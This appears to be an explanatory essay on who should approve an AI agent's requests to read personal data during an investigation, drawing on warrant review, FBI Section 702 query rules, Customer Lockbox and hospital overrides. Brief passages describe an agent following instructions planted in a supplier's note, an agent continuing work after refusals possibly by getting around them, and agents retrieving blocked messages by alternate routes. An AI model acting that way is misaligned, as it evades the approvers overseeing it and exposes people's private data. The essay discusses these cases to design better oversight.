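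The wording of the second request matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an approval request should be organised around consequences rather than the individual command. In its example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. After reading instructions planted in a supplier's note, the agent asks to send a file called report.csv, and the approver can't tell from that name whether the file contains only totals. Similarly, "Open 38 files in the Messages folder" doesn't tell the approver what they would be allowing, whereas "Read private messages between Maria and her mother, her sister and three other people" does.

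The three decisions take an hour in total, with perhaps half an hour for the opening authorisation and a quarter of an hour for each of the others. The saving depends on the sorting, which won't be perfect. If 5% of the 260 "work documents" are really personal, the agent will open 13 private files under the opening authorisation. It should stop reading each one as soon as it recognises that the file is personal, leave the contents out of its notes and add the file to the list of personal items.

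The search terms can also exclude too much. They leave 5,890 files from the right months unopened, and if somebody else leaked the designs using a nickname for the project, the proof may be in one of those files. The investigator should therefore add the names of other people who had access to the designs. If one of the work documents then shows that Maria's manager exported the files in February, the agent has grounds for a fourth request.

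## Who should approve, and do approvers check?

The agent's fourth request is for files that might show Maria's manager exporting the designs, and someone has to approve or refuse it. The investigator is the easiest person to ask, because they know the case and are already at the keyboard, but they also have the strongest reason to approve the request.

American courts have long distrusted this arrangement. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) quotes Justice Robert Jackson, who explained why in 1948. He accepted that police officers draw reasonable inferences from evidence, but wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" should draw them instead of an officer engaged in "the often competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime".

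An investigator who suspects Maria will tend to see an ambiguous message as a promising lead. The investigator benefits from any evidence the agent finds, while Maria bears the harm if it finds only family news. The investigator also wrote the agent's instructions, so refusing a request can mean admitting that they were too broad.

### Five possible approvers

The ratings below are rough judgements, and they assume that each person has the legal power to decide.

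| Approver | Independence | Knowledge of the case | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | High | Mostly limited to what the application contains | Minutes for a routine warrant, days for a contested one | Signs an order that other courts can review |
| Lawyer outside the investigation | Fairly high, unless the lawyer reports to whoever is running it | Good on the legal limits, weaker on the evidence | Hours | Can face professional discipline |
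| Supervisor | Limited, because a solved case is a success for the supervisor too | Good | Minutes | Answers for the team within the organisation |
| Investigator running the agent | None | The best of the five | Seconds | Appears in the log, but as the judge of their own request |
| Owner of the data | Independent of the investigator, but has a stake in the result | Knows the files but not the evidence | Hours or days | Doesn't have to give anyone a reason |

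Approvers who are more independent of an investigation usually know less about the case. A judge who has never heard of Maria depends on the investigator's account of her and may not notice what it leaves out. A supervisor might notice but, like the investigator, probably wants the case solved.

Unlike most approvers, Maria knows what is in the files. She could say at once which of her 38 personal messages are about her mother's health, which nobody else can tell from the metadata. But if she did leak the designs, she would refuse access to the one message that matters, and asking her would reveal what the investigator is looking for. Data owners make much better approvers when they are victims or witnesses, because they often want the investigation to succeed and can point to the relevant messages.

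In a workplace investigation, a lawyer or privacy officer who doesn't report to the person running it should probably approve most requests. The FBI has had its own lawyers approve some searches of Americans' messages. The investigator can reasonably approve requests to open more ordinary work documents, where a mistake does little harm. Sending those to a lawyer too would mainly get the lawyer used to approving requests without checking them.

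### Filter teams and the Baltimore law firm

Letters to a lawyer need a different arrangement, because someone may have to read them to decide whether they are privileged and can't then pass on the contents. Prosecutors in the United States often use a filter team, a group separate from the investigation that removes protected material before the investigators see the rest. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2022) says courts did little to oversee these teams until recently.

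The Fourth Circuit's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* was a sharp change. Federal agents had searched a Baltimore law firm because they suspected one of its partners of obstructing an investigation into a client, another lawyer, who was suspected of helping drug dealers launder money. The agents copied the partner's entire mailbox of about 52,000 emails, but only 116 were to or from the client or contained the client's surname. Many of the others concerned people unconnected to the case, including some whom the same US Attorney's office was investigating or prosecuting for other crimes.

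The filter team consisted of prosecutors and support staff from that office's Greenbelt branch, along with tax agents, drug agents and forensic examiners. The prosecutors on the case worked at the Baltimore branch. The team was to sort the seized files and could send anything it considered unprivileged to the investigators without asking the firm or a court. If it thought a relevant file might be privileged but usable, perhaps with some passages blacked out, it would first consult the partner's lawyer. A court would settle any disagreement.

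A district judge saw nothing wrong with this, because the team had no other role in the case. All three appeal judges disagreed. They held that courts must decide disputes over privilege, and that the magistrate judge who approved the team had wrongly given this job to prosecutors, who had an interest in the outcome. She had also let paralegals and agents who were not lawyers label documents as unprivileged. The court quoted another appeal court, which had said that filter teams leave "the government's fox" in charge of the henhouse. It also cited a recent case in which a Maryland filter team had passed thousands of potentially privileged documents to prosecutors.

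The Fourth Circuit also thought the magistrate judge should have waited until after the search and heard from both sides before approving the team. She approved it five days before the search, after hearing only from the government, so she couldn't have known that 99.8% of the emails would have no apparent link to the client. In 2018, after agents seized files from the lawyer Michael Cohen, a New York judge heard from both sides and then appointed a special master, an outsider who reviews material for the court. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit told the magistrate judge to review the files herself.

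The ruling does not prohibit all filter teams. By the time of the appeal, the district judge had changed the rules so that nothing could reach the prosecutors without the firm's agreement or a court order. Judge Rushing, who joined the decision, noted that the majority had not said the revised rules took over a court's function. *For the Defense*, a magazine for defence lawyers, reports that the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, later distinguished the Baltimore ruling from the case before it in *United States v. Scarfo*. It also reports that the partner in the Baltimore case was acquitted and the client convicted.

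The government had argued that a judge's review would delay the investigation. That is a fair concern with 52,000 emails, but an AI agent could reduce the delay. The law firm's information technology specialist got the figure of 116 from a simple search of the mailbox. An agent could produce such a count in seconds, and a judge would then have a good idea of what the emails were before deciding who should review them. The government also objected, correctly, that search terms can miss relevant emails, but even with a rough count the magistrate judge would have known far more than she did.

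If police were investigating Maria, the safest way to handle the 12 possible lawyer's letters would be to follow the amended Baltimore rules, under which the filter team would release nothing unless Maria's lawyer agreed or a court ordered it. A private employer that sets up a filter team isn't taking over a court's function, but a team from the department investigating Maria would have much the same conflict of interest, so outside lawyers would be a better choice.

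### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Companies that store other people's data have a similar problem when their staff need to look at it. Microsoft sells a feature called Customer Lockbox that lets a customer decide whether a Microsoft engineer may see its content. For Microsoft 365, which includes email and Teams, it works as follows:

1. A customer reports a fault, and the engineer concludes that fixing it requires access to the customer's content.
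2. The engineer submits a request that identifies the customer, the support ticket and the service, and estimates how long the work will take.
3. A Microsoft manager reviews the request. Engineers can't approve their own.
4. If the manager agrees, the customer's designated approver receives an email, signs in and approves or denies the request.
5. If the customer approves, the engineer gets access for at most four hours, and the system then withdraws it automatically. An audit log records what the engineer did.

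If the customer doesn't respond within 12 hours, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. For Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, Microsoft allows four days. Either way, ignoring a request doesn't approve it. Approvals given to an AI agent should expire too, so that permission to read nine of Maria's messages on Tuesday isn't still valid when somebody reopens the case a year later.

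This protection can slow urgent work. Microsoft warns in its instructions for another product that waiting for the customer can delay repairs or prolong an outage. An investigator would face the same problem if a suspect might be deleting evidence, but an agent working on a copy of the evidence can usually wait.

The exceptions to customer approval are broad. On Azure, Microsoft doesn't ask the customer in an emergency, which can include investigating a security or abuse incident. It also doesn't ask when an engineer comes across customer data while fixing something else, or when an outside party makes a legal demand for the data. Directions on Microsoft (2026) still listed all three exceptions in April. Microsoft says emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Still, the customer's veto works best for repairs and may not apply to an investigation.

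The "customer" in Customer Lockbox is the organisation that pays for the service. The procedure protects that organisation from Microsoft, but employees get no protection from their employer. If the engineer needs to open Maria's mailbox, an administrator at her company decides, and the procedure doesn't require anyone to tell Maria.

### How carefully judges read warrant applications

Choosing the right approver does little good if they don't read the request. The best evidence about judges comes from Utah, where police apply for warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo and colleagues analysed 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020.

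The judges approved 93% of applications the first time and 98% eventually. According to Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, these rates leave out applications that officers withdrew before a judge could review them. The median review took three minutes, and one application in ten got a response within a minute.

De Figueiredo and colleagues compared these times with the length of the documents and concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the warrants they approved. They allowed for judges' explanations, such as repeated text and simple drink-driving cases. The recorded times are, if anything, too long, because the clock kept running if a judge opened an application and then did something else. They also read a random sample of approved warrants and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained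 important errors that the judge had missed.

Electronic forms don't seem to be the cause. In a 1985 study, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in American cities and measured a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds. De Figueiredo and colleagues mostly blame judges' working conditions. A Utah judge on warrant duty also deals with arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions, often late at night. The state's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the De Figueiredo study contains inaccuracies and has problems with its methods.

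A hasty approval is hard to correct later. American courts often admit evidence from an invalid warrant if the officers relied on it in good faith, so the first review may be the only one that affects the case. If judges had to review every request an AI agent makes, they would probably spend even less time on each one. They can do more good by setting the limits of a search and deciding whether to widen them.

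### How carefully people check an AI agent's requests

Someone supervising an AI agent may see more requests in an afternoon than a judge sees in a week. This encourages approval fatigue, the tendency to grant requests without reading them when there are many. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission prompts. About 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

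Anthropic also tested whether people notice a bad request. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

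Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it published the study to support replacing most prompts with an AI reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment where a mistake couldn't destroy anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The people who reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

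Users' own accounts point in the same direction. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey found that:

- 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully
- 33.6% skimmed them
- 20.6% approved them by default
- 33.6% had become less careful over time

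People probably check requests less carefully than they report. One interviewee said that reading every request "really is exhausting". Another pointed out that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of having a fast assistant.

About 77% of respondents checked more carefully when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain extra powers, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Almost all (98%) were more comfortable granting read-only access. That makes sense for a programmer worried about losing work, but it is a bad habit in an investigation, because reading personal data is what invades people's privacy.

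About 62% of the same people would never let an agent have sensitive data, and 59% said the same about email or other personal information. But they were deciding about data in their own working lives, and an investigator deciding about Maria's email has much less reason to protect it.

The evidence doesn't directly measure how people respond to requests to read personal files, which Claude Code opens without asking by default. Approvers might judge such requests better, because a request to open messages between Maria and her mother is easier to understand than a line of code. But the command in Anthropic's test was clearly dangerous, while a permissible request for private messages can look almost identical to an improper one.

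### Trusting the agent's description

Approvers can also make mistakes when they see only a few requests, because of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's result less carefully than one's own work. Suppose the agent asks to open five messages with "a contact at the competitor", but has misread the phone number, which belongs to Maria's doctor. An approver who trusts the agent's description of the contact will approve the request even after reading it in full.

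There is some evidence of this from software development. Salerno and colleagues found that 32% of respondents supervised an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. They also describe several recent studies by others:

- In an experiment by Ting Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task had a person's explicit approval.
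- A study of open-source projects found that developers accepted code changes faster, and with fewer comments and reviews, when an AI had helped to write them.
- An eye-tracking experiment found that developers looked for longer at code labelled as AI-written, but didn't review it more thoroughly overall.

The open-source study is the weakest evidence of bias, because people may use AI for simpler changes that need less review. The eye-tracking result is more troubling for anyone who plans to rely on a warning label, because the label changed where developers looked but did not make their review more thorough.

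An agent that is usually right may be harder to supervise than a poor one. If an agent sorts 98 of 100 messages correctly, the approver will get used to finding nothing wrong, and may stop looking before the two errors appear. The approver therefore needs something to check the agent's description against, such as the phone number itself and the company's contact list.

### What an approval rate can show

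An approval rate of 97% or 98% doesn't show whether approvers are checking requests. If 20 of 1,000 requests should be refused, a perfect approver grants the other 980, an approval rate of 98%. A careless approver who refuses 20 requests at random has the same approval rate but will most likely catch none of the bad ones.

Interpreting the rate requires knowing how many requests deserved refusal. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know this for Utah, partly because the state hadn't kept the text of rejected applications for comparison. A reviewer can also do good without refusing anything, because officers who expect a judge to object may gather more evidence first or not apply.

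In Utah, some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than a colleague in the same district. Judges there take turns on duty, so they presumably see a roughly similar mix of applications. The difference suggests that approval sometimes depends on who is on duty. Review times also matter, because a judge can't have carefully read a long document in 60 seconds, however good it was.

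Anthropic reports that users of its AI agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in plans than in permission prompts. Anthropic's planted command is much better evidence than either rate, because the researchers knew the right answer.

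### Getting approvers to check

The most obvious remedy is to send approvers fewer requests. Anthropic's test supports this if fatigue caused the drop from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that testers caught. But even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, so cutting Maria's case from 310 requests to three would help only if the approver could also see what was wrong with a bad request.

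Salerno and colleagues recommend that a request show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings when it can't. Reading private messages can never be undone, so every request to read them would carry the stronger warning, and approvers would soon start to ignore it. It would be more useful for the agent to include the best reason to refuse. In Maria's case, it could point out that 24 of the 38 messages are with her family and matched only one search term, the competitor's name, which is also a common surname.

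A refusal has to be clear as well. One of the practitioners refused several requests from a programming agent, which eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. If an approver refuses access to Maria's messages with her sister, the refusal should cover those messages wherever they are stored, including in an email backup, and the software should block every copy it can identify.

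Some organisations could require approvers to give written reasons. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox for Fabric, its data platform, requires the customer's approver to enter a justification before approving or denying a request. Writing one takes a little thought and gives a later reviewer something to examine. But people soon learn to reuse the same sentence. A study of drug warrants issued in San Diego in 1998 found that officers often established probable cause with standard phrases instead of facts about the case. A reason such as "relevant to the investigation" could apply to any request, unlike one that cites specific facts, such as "Maria exchanged numbers with the sales director on 3 March, and these messages are from the following week".

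An organisation could test whether its approvers catch bad requests by adapting Anthropic's method and occasionally inserting a request they ought to refuse, such as one for messages with a clinic, described as work correspondence. The messages should be invented, so that a mistaken approval reveals nobody's personal data. Ten tests would be enough to identify an approver who barely reads the requests. Someone who catches half of all bad requests has only about a 0.1% chance of catching all ten, compared with 35% for someone who catches 90%.

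A small company would struggle to run enough tests. If each investigation produces three requests and one request in ten is a test, ten tests would take about 33 investigations. Courts couldn't easily use the method either, because officers swear that their warrant applications are true. A court could instead ask a second judge to review a sample of approved warrants without seeing the first judge's decision.

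A second reviewer can also check requests before the agent acts, as the customer does in Customer Lockbox after a Microsoft manager has approved. Suppose two reviewers each catch 13.6% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did. If they work independently, together they will still catch only about 25%. If each assumes that the other has read the request carefully, they may do no better than one reviewer.

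The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first one's answer, and the agent should proceed only if both agree. Because this roughly doubles the work, an organisation should reserve it for requests involving intimate material or people who aren't under suspicion, where reading the wrong file does the most harm.

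## What happened when the FBI needed approval to search for Americans' messages?

The FBI has tried several of these remedies on its own staff. Between 2021 and 2024, it introduced a series of approval rules for searching one collection of intercepted messages for information about Americans. The evidence on how these rules worked is better than for most approval systems, because the US government publishes the number of such searches the FBI makes each year and Justice Department lawyers check them afterwards.

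The messages come from surveillance under Section 702, which targets foreigners abroad but also collects messages from Americans who write to them. A US person query is a search of those messages using a term likely to identify an American, such as a name, phone number or email address. "US person" also includes permanent residents and some American organisations. The FBI doesn't need a warrant for such a query. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), the FBI receives data on only about 3% of the foreigners the government targets, because it gets only what is relevant to its full national security investigations.

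### The rules and the counts

In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that FBI staff had repeatedly searched for Americans without good reason, and that the bureau's procedures, as it applied them, were inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), from 2019 staff had to give a reason for each US person query, but they could pick one from a drop-down menu.

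Improper searches continued. Many came from batch jobs, which run many searches at once with a single justification. One bad decision can therefore produce thousands of improper searches. FBI staff used batch jobs to search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

The FBI then tightened its rules almost every year. The table shows the main changes and the number of US person queries reported each year. Each reporting year runs from December to November, so the 2021 figure covers December 2020 to November 2021.

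| Reporting year | New rules | Reported US person queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user adds it; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; users write their own reasons | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | The Deputy Director approves searches for politicians and journalists | 119,383 |
| 2023 | A lawyer approves every batch; users write the reason before the search instead of after it | 57,094 |
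| 2024 | A lawyer approves every US person query, except in some emergencies | 5,518 |
| 2025 | No new approval rule | 7,413 |

Congress wrote most of these rules into law in April 2024 and added a rule requiring approval for every US person query. The law lets a supervisor or a lawyer approve a query, but the FBI chose to allow only lawyers. Staff may run a query without approval if they reasonably believe it could help prevent death or serious injury.

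The FBI changed its counting method with the 2022 figures. It used to count every search, but now counts each different search term once, however many times staff use it. By the old method, it made up to 3.4 million queries in 2021 and about 200,000 in 2022. The table uses the new method throughout, so the change doesn't explain the falls it shows. But comparing the old-method figure of 200,000 for 2022 with the new-method figure of 57,094 for 2023 greatly overstates the fall.

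The FBI counts search terms rather than people, so one American can account for ten terms if staff search for a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If one term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50 as US person queries.

### Why the numbers fell

The largest fall, of 96%, came between 2021 and 2022. Until the summer of 2021, an employee who searched the FBI's systems automatically searched the Section 702 data too, unless they opted out. The FBI had designed the systems this way so that staff wouldn't overlook a threat, but some staff searched Americans' messages without meaning to or knowing it. After the change, the systems left out the data unless the user asked for it.

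The surveillance court compared the three months after this change with a three-month period earlier in 2021. It found a "precipitous decline" in US person queries, and considered the new default the "only apparent explanation". Lawyers began approving large batches at about the same time, so that conclusion may be slightly too strong. The 2021 figure was also unusually high, mainly because of batch jobs in one investigation into foreign hackers. But the 2022 count was 86% below the 852,894 queries of 2020. Approval of individual searches can hardly have caused the decline, because the FBI didn't require it for searches about politicians and journalists until March 2022, or about most other Americans until 2024.

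Batch approval probably had more effect in 2023. Staff ran about 50 batch jobs a quarter for most of 2022, but only one in the six months from September 2023, when the FBI began to require a lawyer's approval for every batch. That same month, the FBI also removed Section 702 data from a database that had a batch tool, so the approval rule may not explain the whole drop.

Much of the 90% fall in 2024 happened before the rule that a lawyer must approve every US person query. That rule began on 20 April, almost five months into the reporting year. At the average rate for 2023, the FBI would have made about 22,000 queries by then, four times its total for the whole of 2024. The rate must therefore have fallen by at least three-quarters before the rule began. In 2025, the first full year under the rule, the count rose by 34%.

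### Which rules the Inspector General found effective

The Inspector General concluded that most of the reforms had probably helped, but didn't try to measure each one's effect, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The new default had a "major impact" because it ended most accidental searches. Requiring approval for batch searches also seems to have worked. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which checks the FBI's queries, found tens of thousands of improper ones from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. Since September 2023 it has found only two that failed the legal standard.

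That standard requires a foreign intelligence purpose, specific facts and a suitably narrow search. The share of queries the division reviewed that failed the standard fell from 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after April 2024. The division thinks requiring written reasons contributed, because staff who have to type a reason are more likely to consider whether they have one.

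If an AI agent wrote its own reasons for a search, a later reviewer would still have a record, but no person would have had to think before the search. FBI staff could also end up thinking less before they search, because the developers of the bureau's new training tool for queries are exploring whether machine learning could help staff write their reasons.

In the year after lawyers began approving every US person query, the division checked all 9,089 that staff had labelled as such (this figure includes repeats). It found that 127 broke the rules, including 68 that failed the legal standard:

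- 37 contained typing errors.
- 13 were too broad, nearly always because the user left out a limit that the lawyer had approved.
- 18 didn't have enough facts behind them.

Most of the other 59 went ahead without the required approval. The FBI's system prompts users to enter the approver's name and the date, but the approval form is separate.

Staff who had approval therefore went wrong mainly by running a different search from the one the lawyer had approved. This should be easy to avoid with an agent, because software can pass the approved terms and limits directly to the search tool.

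These results are more informative than an approval rate because reviewers compared each query with a legal standard. But the Inspector General relied on the division's judgements and covered only one year. The division also checks only samples of the queries that staff label as about foreigners. In those samples, 66 of about 11,200 queries (0.6%) were actually about US persons, and most of those 66 had not gone to the lawyer first. In an earlier case, an employee used the wrong label to avoid writing a reason for the query.

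The strictest rule required approval from the Deputy Director, the FBI's second-in-command. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he considered whether each search was necessary as well as lawful, and whether the FBI could get the information in a less intrusive way. He sometimes sent requests back to be narrowed, and he refused a few. The division has found no search in this category since April 2024 that failed the legal standard. However, some requests waited weeks or months. One employee also ran seven searches about the media without asking the Deputy Director, and the lawyer who approved them hadn't reminded the employee to ask.

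The FBI doesn't keep track of requests that the Deputy Director turns down, although refusals are some of the best evidence that an approver is exercising judgement. The Inspector General recommended that the FBI start tracking them, and the FBI objected that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The Inspector General replied that a spreadsheet would be enough.

### The advanced filter function

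FBI staff run most of their Section 702 queries in a database that the Inspector General calls System 1. Its "advanced filter function" lets a user look through a foreign target's messages, see a list of the "participants" who have communicated with that target, and select one to read that person's messages.

Suppose Maria is American, and the competitor's sales director lives abroad and is a Section 702 target. An FBI analyst who types Maria's name into the search box has to label her as a US person, give a reason and name the lawyer who approved the search. But until early 2025, an analyst could select Maria from the director's list of participants and read her messages with the director without doing any of this. The software didn't treat the selection as a query, so it didn't require approval or keep a record. So the FBI left these searches out of its annual count, and nobody audited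 them.

The National Security Division learned of the function in August 2024 and told the surveillance court. The division's lawyers, who have no access to System 1 themselves but sometimes watch FBI staff use it, concluded that using the filter counted as a query under the existing law. The FBI switched the function off in early 2025, changed it to record each use and show the usual prompts, and switched it back on later that year.

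Nobody knows how often staff used the filter to read Americans' messages. The division thought most of these searches had probably met the legal standard, because the filter only narrowed an earlier search that had to meet it. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the FBI's approval rule was meant to control the singling out of one American among a foreign suspect's contacts, which is a different intrusion from reading the suspect's messages.

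Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. Its writers are from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants warrants for these searches. The claim is correct, and earlier totals may also be too low, because it isn't clear how long the function had been in use. The missing searches are unlikely to account for the fall from almost three million queries to 119,383, but they could considerably change a total as small as 5,518.

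### Too few searches or too many?

Several officials at the FBI and the Justice Department told the Inspector General they were very concerned about the decline, fearing that staff were no longer running searches they ought to run and that the FBI could miss a threat. Some blamed the paperwork needed for approval. Others blamed fear of discipline, or "audit fatigue" among staff who had to answer questions about the same search from two offices. Because many searches find nothing, an employee may decide that running one isn't worth the effort.

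There is little evidence for this. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has analysed why the count fell. None of the staff who run queries told the Inspector General that they were reluctant to do so, though they had heard that colleagues were. Some staff talk of "FISA jail", but the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it decided between June 2023 and November 2024. Since June 2023, one field office has required a written reason and a lawyer's approval for every Section 702 query, even queries about foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers could handle the workload and agents appreciated the "top cover".

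The concern is still hard to dismiss because the audits examine only the searches that staff run. If an employee decides not to search for someone who turns out to be dangerous, reviewers have no query to check. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution".

The Brennan Center's writers draw a different conclusion from the same figures, arguing in Just Security that several thousand warrantless searches are still far too many and that the FBI's approval of its own searches can't replace a judge's. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that a US person query is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, and a trial court later ruled that the warrantless searches in that case were unconstitutional.

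The government used to object that requiring warrants for more than 200,000 queries a year would overwhelm the courts. That objection is much weaker now. Most proposals for a warrant rule would also let the FBI first check whether the American had been in contact with a target, which the Brennan Center's writers say would reduce applications by 62% to 98%. On the 2025 figures, that would leave about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The writers also think warrants would relieve audit fatigue, because the worst an agent with a weak case would risk is a judge's refusal.

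However, a warrant rule would change the test as well as the approver. An FBI lawyer asks whether a search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, while a judge would normally require probable cause, which an early tip often can't provide. In 2025 the FBI used 786 search terms mainly to protect the person it was searching for, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. The FBI would have no grounds to suspect most of these people, so it would need either their consent or an exception to the warrant rule. The proposals include some exceptions for security needs.

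The three-minute reviews in Utah suggest that judges don't always read applications carefully either. A warrant rule would also not have covered the filter if the software applied the rule only to the search box, because staff who used the filter never made a request.

### The law since June 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance has continued because orders already issued under the law remain in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. The Brennan Center made the same point before the lapse, in response to warnings that the surveillance would "go dark". The agencies can keep collecting messages until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

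The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that the FBI can also continue to search for Americans' messages. The FBI's approval rules should last as long as the surveillance court's orders, because the rules are part of the querying procedures that the court approves. The Justice Department's legal duty to audit every US person query was due to end in April 2026 at the latest. The Inspector General recommended that the National Security Division keep checking every query anyway, and the FBI said it would continue to work with the division on this.

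In late November 2026, Congress was still arguing over whether to renew Section 702. The government credits the law with supplying information for over 60% of the president's daily briefing, according to Michigan Public (2026). *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters wanted to extend it through the annual defence bill before the new Congress took office. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewal without major reforms, and had long wanted a warrant requirement.

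### Retrieving messages without a query

Using the FBI's filter counted as a query under the legal definition, which includes any use of "one or more terms to retrieve" the data, whether the user types a name or selects it from a list. But the software prompted for approval only when someone used the ordinary search function.

An AI agent has many more ways to retrieve a person's messages without searching for their name. It can sort a mailbox by sender, open every message in a thread, or look for messages similar in meaning to one it has already read. The NSA's rules deliberately leave some automated "processing" outside the definition of a query, which makes "query" even less useful as a trigger for approval.

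An agent may also find these routes sooner than an employee would, because it tries another tool when one fails. If the software stops it from searching for Maria's brother by name, it may open his conversation from her contact list instead, even without trying to evade the rule.

It is therefore safer to base the rule on the data a tool returns. In Maria's case, the investigator could require approval before any tool gives the agent the content of her brother's messages. Software can check the senders and recipients of each result before passing it to the agent. This could stop the agent too often in group conversations, but the approver could allow it from the start to read any conversation that includes the sales director.

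The FBI's default setting is also worth copying. If the agent's tools leave out Maria's phone backup until the investigator adds it, a broad search of her laptop can't open the backup by accident. The software should record everything the agent retrieves, including through tools that nobody thought needed approval. When the National Security Division discovered the filter, it couldn't check the earlier searches because System 1 had kept no record of them.

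## Can approval be given in advance, or by another AI?

A standing approval is given in advance for a whole class of steps, such as letting the agent read any conversation that includes the sales director without asking each time. Other ways to avoid deciding every request individually are to let the investigator override the requirement in an emergency and explain it afterwards, have a model predict what the approver would say, or have an AI reviewer make the decision. All of these save time and may reduce approval fatigue, but the agent then takes some steps before any person has looked at them.

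### Standing approvals

The opening authorisation in Maria's case was a standing approval, since it let the agent read 260 work documents without asking again. It was fairly safe because the approver had fixed the dates and search terms and ruled out the phone backup. A cap on the number of documents would make it safer. If the approver expects a few hundred, the software can stop the agent at 400, in case a badly chosen search term matches 5,000.

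People often make standing approvals too broad. Users of Claude Code can write rules that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written one by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. In an investigation, a rule such as "allow the forensic toolkit" would be just as broad, because the toolkit can open every file on the drive. A standing approval should therefore specify the data the agent may read as well as the tools it may use.

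Approval should also be easy to withdraw. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. The five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026 were generally better at this. But in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without the access, but an old session still had it when reopened.

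An expiry date, like the one in Customer Lockbox, would end that access without anyone having to remember to withdraw it. Renewing the approval should require a current reason.

A standing approval also shouldn't let the agent choose whom to investigate. Approval to read "any conversation that includes the sales director" is acceptable because the approver has considered why the director matters. Approval to investigate "anyone Maria wrote to in March" would cover her doctor and her sister, whom the approver may not have considered.

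### Emergency overrides in hospitals

Suppose the agent finds a work email suggesting that one of Maria's colleagues is about to harm himself, and the phone backup may show where he is. The investigator shouldn't have to wait hours for a lawyer, and the FBI's rules make a similar exception for threats to life. Hospitals have long used overrides like this, which they call "breaking the glass". A doctor without access to a patient's record can open it anyway after giving a reason. The system logs the override, and someone is supposed to review it.

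Staff may routinely override access limits. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, staff had used overrides to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were preset or uninformative.

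A hospital in Porto used an override to enforce a Portuguese law that limits who may see genetic information. Staff outside the authorised group saw a warning about the law and the possible consequences, and had to select or write a reason. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, reports 5,608 attempts by these staff between May 2009 and December 2012. The staff went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in 45%. The warning evidently deterred some people, although most who gave up just closed the window, and some may have tried again later.

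Staff often gave reasons that were of little use to a reviewer. One person chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for all 131 of their overrides. But in about half of the reasons that staff wrote themselves, they said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. If that was true, the hospital needed to correct its access list more than discipline anyone. Frequent overrides in an investigation could similarly show that the ordinary limits are too strict.

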